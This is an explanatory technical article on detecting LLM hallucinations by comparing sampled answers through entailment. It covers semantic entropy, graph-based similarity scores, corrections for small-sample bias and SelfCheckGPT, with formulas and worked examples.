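# Detecting Hallucinations by Entailment Between Samples and by the Meaning of Alternative Tokens: Methods, Cost and Granularity

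## Hallucination, uncertainty and entailment: the basic ideas

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Hallucination detection is the attempt to find the false parts automatically. One way is to check each statement against a reference work or database, which helps only where such a source covers the topic. Other methods need no outside source and instead estimate how uncertain the model was when it produced a statement, treating high uncertainty as a sign that the statement may be false.

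Two families of hallucination detection methods compare meanings. One has the model answer the same question several times and tests whether the answers agree. The other takes a single answer and tests whether the words the model nearly produced would have changed its meaning. Both start from the probabilities the model assigns to text and use a classifier that labels whether one text follows from another.

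### From probabilities to an answer

An LLM produces text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. That product shrinks with every token, so a long answer has a low probability even when nothing is wrong with it.

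How the program picks the token is a separate choice. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, describe the usual options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability at temperature T is

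$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling does this by drawing only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

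A model at a temperature above zero gives different answers to the same prompt because one different token early in an answer can change everything after it. Detectors exploit this variation by generating several answers to the same prompt. The main answer, which the user sees, usually comes from a temperature at or near zero, and the other answers, called samples, come from a higher one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generated the main answer at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) generated the main answer at temperature 0.1 and ten samples at temperature 1.

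It is unclear how much the exact sampling temperature matters. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so they cover more of the answers the model might have given, but it also makes each sample less accurate. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that an intermediate temperature of 0.5 gave the best detection on trivia questions. However, Farquhar, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) report no particular sensitivity to the details of sampling.

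### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is generated content that is false or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which lack support in the material supplied with the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which lack support in the knowledge the model should have encountered in training. A sentence in a summary can therefore be true and still be an intrinsic hallucination, if the summarised document does not support it.

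A confabulation is a hallucination that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an LLM is asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given the same prompt each time, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a common explanation is that training rewards fluent answers more than abstaining, so a model answers even when it lacks the knowledge to do so.

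Many other errors recur from sample to sample. A model whose training text repeats a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agree but are wrong. Comparing the answers cannot expose such an error because they do not disagree. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, and say that their method does not guarantee factuality.

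### Why uncertainty might reveal an error

Uncertainty can help detect hallucinations because of how models learn. Manakul and colleagues compare two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi probably appears many times in the training text, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. Thousands of people are named John Smith, so the distribution over professions may be nearly flat. The model still outputs a word, and a word drawn from a flat distribution is quite likely to be wrong. The flatness can be measured without any reference text.

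This heuristic is plausible but can fail in both directions. A distribution can be flat because many continuations are acceptable, or sharply peaked on a falsehood. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets and found that their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The test used three small models from 2023, so the result may not hold for larger systems, but it shows that the link cannot be assumed.

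### One answer in several wordings

Even if the link holds, reading uncertainty directly from the probabilities is a problem, because a model assigns them to strings of tokens, and many strings can express the same answer.

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For possible outputs with probabilities p_i it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads out. Kuhn and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of France?" as an example. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, and the probability is split between different cities. If the outputs are instead "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, the entropy is still 0.94, because the formula uses only the three probabilities, even though two of the outputs now name the same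 city. Adding the probabilities of those two outputs before calculating the entropy gives an entropy over meanings of 0.33.

So raw probabilities can make a confident model look uncertain just because the answer can be phrased well in several ways. Semantic entropy, the best-known method of the first family, corrects for this by grouping samples with the same meaning before computing the entropy.

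The same fault appears at a single position inside an answer. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between "art" and "painting". If the probability is split between the two words, each looks doubtful, even though either would leave the text equally factual. The paper's method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), measures how much of the probability lies on alternatives that keep the claim's meaning rather than on those that contradict it. Both corrections need an automatic way to tell whether two pieces of text mean the same thing.

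### Entailment as a test of meaning

Text A entails text B if a reader of A would conclude that B is true. This is looser than entailment in logic, because the reader may use ordinary knowledge of the world. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels to the relation between them. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), the label is entailment if the hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it is necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true, and neutral if neither condition applies.

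Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may be true, but the premise does not establish it.

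NLI models learn from hundreds of thousands of such pairs. Bowman and colleagues collected about 570,000, all built on photo captions, and Williams and colleagues added 433,000 from ten kinds of written and spoken English. The second collection, MultiNLI, matters most here because Kuhn and colleagues, Manakul and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues all used versions of DeBERTa fine-tuned on it, either by themselves or by other researchers. The classifier assigns a probability to each label, so a detector can use either the most probable label or the probabilities themselves.

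Annotators often disagree about these labels. When five people labelled the same MultiNLI pair, all five agreed in only 58% of cases, although individual labels matched the majority about 89% of the time. Some of the difficulty comes from not knowing whether two texts refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they do not. The caption data largely avoids this problem because both texts describe one photo. A detector that compares two answers to one question can similarly assume that both refer to the same thing, so Kuhn and colleagues place the question in front of each answer before they run the classifier. The question also supplies missing content. "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the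 capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Entailment in one direction does not show that two texts mean the same. "The service was launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service was launched in 1998", but the second does not entail the first because it doesn't give the day. If each text entails the other, neither contains information that the other lacks. This is called bidirectional entailment. A workable test for equal meaning is therefore to run the classifier twice, swapping the texts for the second run, and accept the pair only if both runs return entailment. Kuhn and colleagues checked the test against 300 model outputs they labelled by hand, and found it accurate in 92.7% of cases on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage.

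The entailment test can be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an LLM answered a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched, sometimes with the full date and sometimes with only the year. The test put those answers into separate groups, so the method wrongly reported a confabulation. Whether the missing day and month count as a difference in meaning depends on what the person asking wanted, which a general-purpose classifier cannot determine from the two answers.

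### Access, granularity and AUROC

White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or internal states, while black-box methods need only the text it generates. Manakul and colleagues use the term grey-box for methods that need the probabilities but not the internal states, though most later work counts these as white-box. The difference matters in practice because the provider of a commercial model decides what its users can see. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so for that model they estimated the probability of each meaning by counting samples.

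Granularity is the size of the unit that receives a score, which may be a whole answer, a sentence, a claim, a reasoning step or a single token. A claim is a short statement, extracted from an answer, that can be true or false by itself. A step is one part of a written chain of reasoning, such as a line of algebra. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, one sentence of a generated biography credits Madonna with 20 Grammy Awards, a Golden Globe and an Emmy, and the number of awards is wrong. A sentence score can only mark the whole list as doubtful, whereas a claim score can single out the number. Such mixed sentences are common. Annotators in the study by Manakul and colleagues judged 631 of 1,908 GPT-3 sentences to be partly wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares samples to score single facts, and reports that this helps to correct hallucinations significantly more than sentence-level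 detection does.

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random wrong item gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot be used to choose the score at which a user should stop trusting an answer.

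Some papers instead report the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores the share of wrong items in the test. In the GPT-3 data of Manakul and colleagues, 73% of sentences contained some error, so guessing scored 72.96 out of 100. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.21, only about 10 points higher.

In these terms, the two families differ as follows.

| | Comparing samples | Comparing alternative tokens |
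|---|---|---|
| What is compared | The meanings of several answers to one prompt | The meaning of one answer with and without a word replaced by a likely alternative |
| Answers generated | The main answer and several samples, often 10 or 20 | The main answer only |
| Access needed | Black-box is enough; some versions also use token probabilities | White-box: token probabilities |
| Unit scored | The whole answer in the basic form; sentences or claims in extended forms | Single words, whose scores combine into a score for each claim |

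## Semantic entropy: grouping sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. Both versions need only a model that can answer the same question several times and a classifier that tests entailment, with no training or labelled examples.

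### How the algorithm groups the answers

1. Put the question to the model N times at a temperature well above zero, and keep the N answers.
2. Open a cluster with the first answer, which becomes the representative of that cluster.
3. Compare the next answer with the representative of every existing cluster, running the entailment classifier once in each direction. If both runs return entailment, the answer joins that cluster. If no cluster accepts it, it opens a new one and becomes its representative. Repeat this until every answer has a cluster.
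4. Estimate the probability of each cluster and compute the entropy of these probabilities.
5. Flag the answer as a likely confabulation if the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the question is which river flows through Vienna, and the model gives ten answers in ten different wordings. Six name the Danube, three the Rhine and one the Elbe. The first answer, "The Danube", starts a cluster. The second, "Vienna lies on the Danube", joins it because the two answers entail each other when the question is placed before both. The third, "It is the Rhine", fails this two-way entailment test and starts a second cluster. After ten answers there are three clusters, with 6, 3 and 1 members.

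Comparing each answer with only one representative per cluster saves work. This should be enough, because if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should also mean the same as C. Ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all share one meaning and 45 if they all differ in meaning.

Kuhn and colleagues classified entailment with DeBERTa, an NLI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues tested both DeBERTa and general-purpose LLMs, and settled on GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection. They give GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and ask whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The best-known results for semantic entropy therefore depend on a second LLM to judge the answers of the first.

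The answers must also be drawn at random from the model's distribution, because the method uses them to estimate that distribution. Kuhn and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a variant of beam search, a procedure that extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable. Beam search made the answers about half as diverse, and the AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

### From clusters to an entropy

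There are two ways to estimate the probability of a cluster. One uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of each answer. Because the probability of an answer shrinks with every token, Farquhar and colleagues first adjust for length. For an answer s with L tokens and a question x, they average the log-probabilities of the tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

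$$\tilde{P}(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

They then add these values within each cluster, divide by the total over all clusters, and compute the entropy:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i}\tilde{P}(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j}\tilde{P}(s)}, \qquad SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

The division is necessary because the length-adjusted values can add up to more than one. The length adjustment assumes that longer answers are not more uncertain than shorter ones. Farquhar and colleagues note that it has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

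The other way ignores the token probabilities and counts answers. If cluster i holds n_i of the N answers, then

$$P(C_i) = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

and the entropy formula stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy. In the Vienna example the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Without the clustering step, the ten wordings would count as ten separate outcomes with probability 0.1 each, and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value that ten samples allow.

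The weighted formula can give a different result for the same clusters. Suppose the length-adjusted probability is 0.8 for each Danube answer, 0.6 for each Rhine answer and 0.3 for the Elbe answer. The cluster sums are 4.8, 1.8 and 0.3, and dividing them by their total gives 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The entropy is then 0.74, lower than the unweighted 0.90 because the model also gave lower probabilities to its less common answers.

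The weighted formula needs token probabilities, while the discrete one needs only the text of the answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, lists semantic entropy among the methods that require probabilities, but this is true only of the weighted formula. Users without token probabilities seem to lose little. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the cluster probabilities from the two formulas and found them nearly identical on average across five models and four datasets. The token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning appeared among the samples, because the weighted formula then gave it less weight.

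In the final step of the 2023 paper's method, Kuhn and colleagues instead averaged the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities, giving every cluster the same weight. They describe this as an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but a plain average counts a meaning that came up once as heavily as one that came up nine times. If a model gives two meanings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, but the plain average is 1.20 once both meanings have appeared, and further samples do not correct it. Scores from the two published formulas are therefore not comparable, although both are called semantic entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objected more generally that the 2023 paper had introduced semantic entropy without a proper theoretical grounding, and derived the measure from established uncertainty measures for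 classifiers.

### Choosing a threshold

With ten samples, the discrete entropy can take only a few dozen values. The table gives some of them.

| Cluster sizes among ten samples | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.33 flags every question on which even one sample disagrees. A threshold of 1 would not flag the Vienna question. Thresholds don't carry over between setups, because the range of the score depends on the number of samples and the base of the logarithm. Some papers use base 2, which turns 0.90 nats into 1.30 bits.

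Farquhar and colleagues also report a measure closer to practical use than AUROC, which doesn't determine where to set the threshold. They let a system refuse the questions with the highest entropy and compute its accuracy on the rest. They then plot this accuracy against the share of questions refused, and the area under the curve summarises how much refusing helps. An operator can set the threshold by deciding how many questions the system may leave unanswered.

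The score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, whatever the threshold. In the *Nature* experiments on short answers, the calculation excludes the main answer, so the Vienna question has an entropy of 0.90 whether its main answer is "the Rhine" or "the Danube".

### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school word problems). They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few errors when given them. Six models answered in single sentences averaging 96 characters: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The team drew ten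 samples per question.

The paper compares semantic entropy with three other scores. Naive entropy uses the same samples but treats every wording as a separate outcome. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown its main answer alongside its sampled answers and asked whether the main answer is true. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be correct. The averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset were as follows.

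| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Naive entropy is the most informative comparison because it differs from semantic entropy mainly in not grouping answers by meaning. Grouping raised the AUROC by about 0.10. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues expected that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

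The earlier experiments of Kuhn and colleagues help explain why the method works. They again drew ten samples, using OPT, an older model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the samples contained an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it answered incorrectly. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy, so most of the signal on trivia came from the number of meanings and less from how the samples were distributed among them. On questions about a supplied passage, the averages were closer, at 1.27 and 1.77 meanings, and counting did worse relative to semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.77.

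The *Nature* test counted every wrong answer as an error, including errors that the model repeats consistently and that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because embedding regression can in theory detect other kinds of error and still scored lower than semantic entropy. This second argument is weaker because the embedding regression was a simple classifier trained on 400 questions per dataset, so its low score may reflect its own limits as much as the mix of errors.

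These results are for models from 2023. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, applied the discrete version to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three of the same collections. The AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.778 and averaged about 0.71, so the method does not always reach the 0.79 reported in *Nature*. The lower figures do not prove that newer models are harder to check, because the sampling temperature and the test for correct answers also differed from those in *Nature*.

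The same paper found that when Llama 3 8B hallucinated on SQuAD questions, it produced ten identical outputs in about 12% of cases. Semantic entropy misses these errors because it is zero when all the outputs are identical, so no threshold can separate them from correct answers that the model also repeats. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar described confident and systematic failures as the most dangerous.

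High entropy can mislead too, because some questions have several correct answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions, one of which asks for a classical piece by Beethoven. A model that names a different piece each time gets a high semantic entropy without making an error. The score measures the diversity of meanings, and it indicates errors only where a question has one correct answer.

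### Errors in the clustering

The algorithm compares each answer with a single representative of each cluster because it assumes that having the same meaning is transitive. The classifier's labels may not be transitive, however. It may label A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. The score then depends on the order of the samples. If B comes first, it becomes the representative, both A and C join it, and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins A but C forms its own cluster, and the discrete entropy of the same three answers is 0.64.

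Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that it was not noticeable in practice, because most pairs of answers they inspected looked clearly equivalent or clearly different. They did not measure how often a different order would have changed the clusters. Their impression is plausible for answers of a few words, but longer answers leave more room for partial overlap, which can produce chains of near-equivalent answers.

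Missed entailments matter more because they always raise the entropy. If the classifier fails to match one of the six Danube answers to the others, the cluster sizes become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17. If all ten answers agree and the classifier misses one, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, which may be enough to flag a correct answer. The opposite mistake, accepting a Rhine answer as equivalent to a Danube answer, lowers the entropy by merging two different meanings.

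McCabe and colleagues checked the clustering against human judgement. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 131 questions 100 times, and an annotator sorted the answers by meaning. For some questions the annotator found only one meaning, so separating any pair of answers was an error. An NLI model wrongly separated about 11% of these pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, used as the entailment classifier, separated about 20%. One stray answer among ten would also separate 20% of the pairs (9 of 45). Where the annotator found several meanings, the NLI model agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. The answers were at most a few words long, so the classifiers had an easy task.

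The classifier's accuracy also depends on the quality of the samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that many answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 were nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage. The equivalence test was right in only 61% of 100 cases that they checked by hand at this temperature, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers can therefore make grouping them by meaning less accurate.

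One remedy is a looser rule for joining a cluster. Lin and colleagues merged two answers if the classifier gave entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions, regardless of the probability it gave to the neutral label. An answer that gives only a year can then join one that gives the full date, since the two do not contradict each other. This rule misses fewer equivalences, but it can also merge answers that are merely compatible.

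### Replacing clusters with a graph of similarities

A yes-or-no decision about equivalence discards information that the classifier provides. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model has to name the city whose patron god was Zeus. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different, yet a clustering algorithm must either join or separate them. Lin and colleagues use degrees of similarity instead.

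Lin and colleagues treat each sampled answer as a node in a graph. The weight w_ij of the link between answers i and j is their similarity, which is the average of the probability that i entails j and the probability that j entails i. It lies between 0 and 1, and each answer has a similarity of about 1 to itself. The degree of an answer, d_i, is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself. They derive three scores from this graph.

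The degree score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

$$U_{Deg} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(1 - w_{ij})$$

Suppose the similarities in the Vienna example are exactly 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The degrees are then 6 for each Danube answer, 3 for each Rhine answer and 1 for the Elbe answer, and the score is 0.54. Dividing an answer's degree by m also gives a confidence for that answer, which is 0.6 for each Danube answer, 0.3 for each Rhine answer and 0.1 for the Elbe answer. Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so it cannot distinguish between the answers in this way.

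The eigenvalue score is a continuous version of the number of clusters. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The normalised Laplacian of the graph is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

and, with eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_m, the score is

$$U_{EigV} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

If answers are either fully similar or not similar at all, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group, and its other eigenvalues are one. The score is then the number of groups, which is 3 in the Vienna example. Intermediate similarities give intermediate counts. For two answers with similarity w, the score is 2/(1 + w), which gives one meaning if w = 1, 1.33 if w = 0.5, and two if w = 0.

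The eccentricity score uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues to give each answer coordinates, so that similar answers lie close together. An answer's distance from the centre of all answers measures how unusual it is, and the combined distances measure the uncertainty of the question.

Lin and colleagues compared these scores with semantic entropy on three question collections, using 20 samples per question. Their main measure was again the area under the curve of accuracy against refusals, on a scale of 0 to 100. For LLaMA 13B on TriviaQA, random refusals gave 61.2, and a perfect ranking would have given 87.0. Semantic entropy reached 79.2, and the three graph scores reached between 84.7 and 85.3, even though only semantic entropy had access to token probabilities. Answering only the half of the questions with the best degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.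 The graph scores' advantage was usually smaller with other models and collections, and for LLaMA 2 on TriviaQA semantic entropy scored higher, with 94.0 against about 93.1.

The definition of similarity mattered more than the choice among the three scores. Lin and colleagues also tried counting two answers as similar if they did not contradict each other, but this worked less well than using entailment. In one example, they sampled ten answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating. One answer was fleas, another was returning soldiers, and several made little sense. Few of the answers contradict each other, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score is low even though most of them are poor. The score based on entailment probabilities is correctly high because the answers do not entail each other.

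Among later methods, kernel language entropy computes an entropy from a smoothed graph of the similarities between answers. Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy adds up the similarities without forming clusters, and semantic density weights the distances between meanings by the probabilities of the answers. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) write in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* that these methods detect confabulations better, but are still sensitive to the quality of the clustering, the choice of similarity function and fluctuations in the model's probabilities.

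### Too few samples

Even with perfect clustering, the entropy estimated from ten samples is too low on average. In the earlier example, a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.33. In about 35% of cases, all ten samples express the common meaning and the discrete entropy is zero. In other cases the rare meaning turns up too often and the estimate is too high, but not by enough to offset the zeros, so the average estimate over many repetitions is about 0.27.

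The shortfall grows with the number of possible meanings, because meanings missing from the samples add nothing to the sum. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. In this model, ten samples miss at least one meaning on average when there are more than four possible meanings.

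The true entropy of a real model's answers is unknown, so the bias was measured against a reference value computed using the weighted formula with 100 samples. A check had shown that additional samples added little new information well before that point. The test covered five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. With ten samples, both the discrete and the weighted formula underestimated the reference value on average. Token probabilities don't remove this bias from the weighted formula because they are available only for answers the model has produced.

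Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers who have caught a limited number of animals want to know how many species they have not yet seen. The useful clue is the number of species seen exactly once. If many meanings have appeared only once, there are probably more to come. With n samples, k observed meanings and f_1 meanings observed once, the estimated coverage and the estimated total number of meanings are

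$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \hat{S} = \frac{k}{\hat{C}} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

In the Vienna example n is 10, k is 3 and f_1 is 1, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3.33. The corrected entropy is

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat{C}p_i\ln(\hat{C}p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}p_i)^n}$$

where p_i is the share of samples in cluster i. Multiplying each share by the coverage leaves some probability for meanings that have not appeared. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this probability shows up at least once in n samples. It is close to one for common meanings and smaller for rare ones, so a rare meaning that did appear also stands in for others that did not. For the Vienna example, the corrected entropy is 1.06 instead of 0.90.

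The formula based on meanings that appear only once predicts no further meanings if every meaning has appeared at least twice, and it divides by zero if all ten samples differ in meaning. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with the eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues, which also estimates the number of meanings. They take the larger of the two estimates, or the eigenvalue score alone if all samples differ, and set the coverage to k divided by the result.

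The correction reduced the error for every model and dataset tested. The gain was largest on BioASQ, whose questions can have up to 15 reference answers. There the correction lowered the mean squared error from between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model, to between 0.69 and 0.83. On HotpotQA, whose questions have a single correct answer, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B. The correction can also overestimate the entropy. On three questions, a very rare second meaning happened to appear among the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

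Small samples bias the score downward and missed entailments push it upward, so an uncorrected score may be roughly right because the two errors cancel. McCabe and colleagues kept the clusters fixed in their experiments and corrected only the bias from small samples. If the classifier wrongly splits a cluster, each stray answer counts as a meaning seen only once. The correction then raises the estimated number of unseen meanings, which inflates the score further.

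A more accurate entropy estimate improves detection only if it changes how the score ranks questions. The small-sample bias affects this ranking because it is larger for questions with many rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven uncertainty scores by how often each beat the others in AUROC, and the corrected entropy ranked above the discrete and weighted versions of semantic entropy. However, the eigenvalue score and the combined estimate of the number of meanings ranked at least as high, although they ignore how the samples are distributed among the meanings.

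In this ranking, entropy over exact wordings placed above semantic entropy, but in the *Nature* experiments it trailed by 0.10. McCabe and colleagues used other models and a smaller entailment classifier, and they supplied context passages with the HotpotQA questions, whereas Farquhar and colleagues withheld such passages. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. The benefit of grouping answers by meaning therefore depends on the setup, and anyone using the original formula with ten samples cannot assume the margin reported in 2024.

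## Checking single sentences and claims against other samples

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, which does not help a reader find the false statement in a page-long answer. It also works poorly on long answers because two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other. Each includes details that the other leaves out, so clustering by two-way entailment puts nearly every sample in its own group. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that graded similarity measures instead give high scores to all long answers to the same prompt, whatever their factual differences. When GPT-3.5 wrote biographies, the number of distinct meanings among the samples had a correlation of only −0.12 with the share of correct facts, while a score that compared the samples sentence by sentence had a correlation of −0.71.

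### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each sentence of the main answer separately.

1. Split the main answer into sentences.
2. Sample N further answers to the same prompt.
3. For every sentence and every sample, run an NLI model with the whole sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis.
4. Average the resulting contradiction scores over the samples.

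The classifier runs in one direction only, because a sample can support a sentence while containing much else. If z_e and z_c are the classifier's logits for entailment and contradiction, the score of sentence r_i against sample S^n is

$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e) + \exp(z_c)}$$

and the score of the sentence is

$$S_{NLI}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

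A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. The formula leaves out the neutral label, so the fraction is the ordinary contradiction probability divided by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities.

Suppose a model writes a biography of a fictional doctor, Anna Berg, with the sentence "Anna Berg studied medicine in Uppsala." Five more biographies from the same model might give these results:

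| The sample's account of her studies | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine in Uppsala | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trained as a doctor in Uppsala | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Medicine in Stockholm | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Law in Lund | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.52, so the sentence looks doubtful but not clearly false.

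A variant of the method replaces the NLI model with an LLM. The prompt contains one sample, one sentence and the question of whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average over the samples. This needs a capable model, as Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a smaller version of GPT-3 could not do the task. GPT-3 and ChatGPT could, but they gave the same answer as each other on only 82% of 7,632 sentence-sample pairs.

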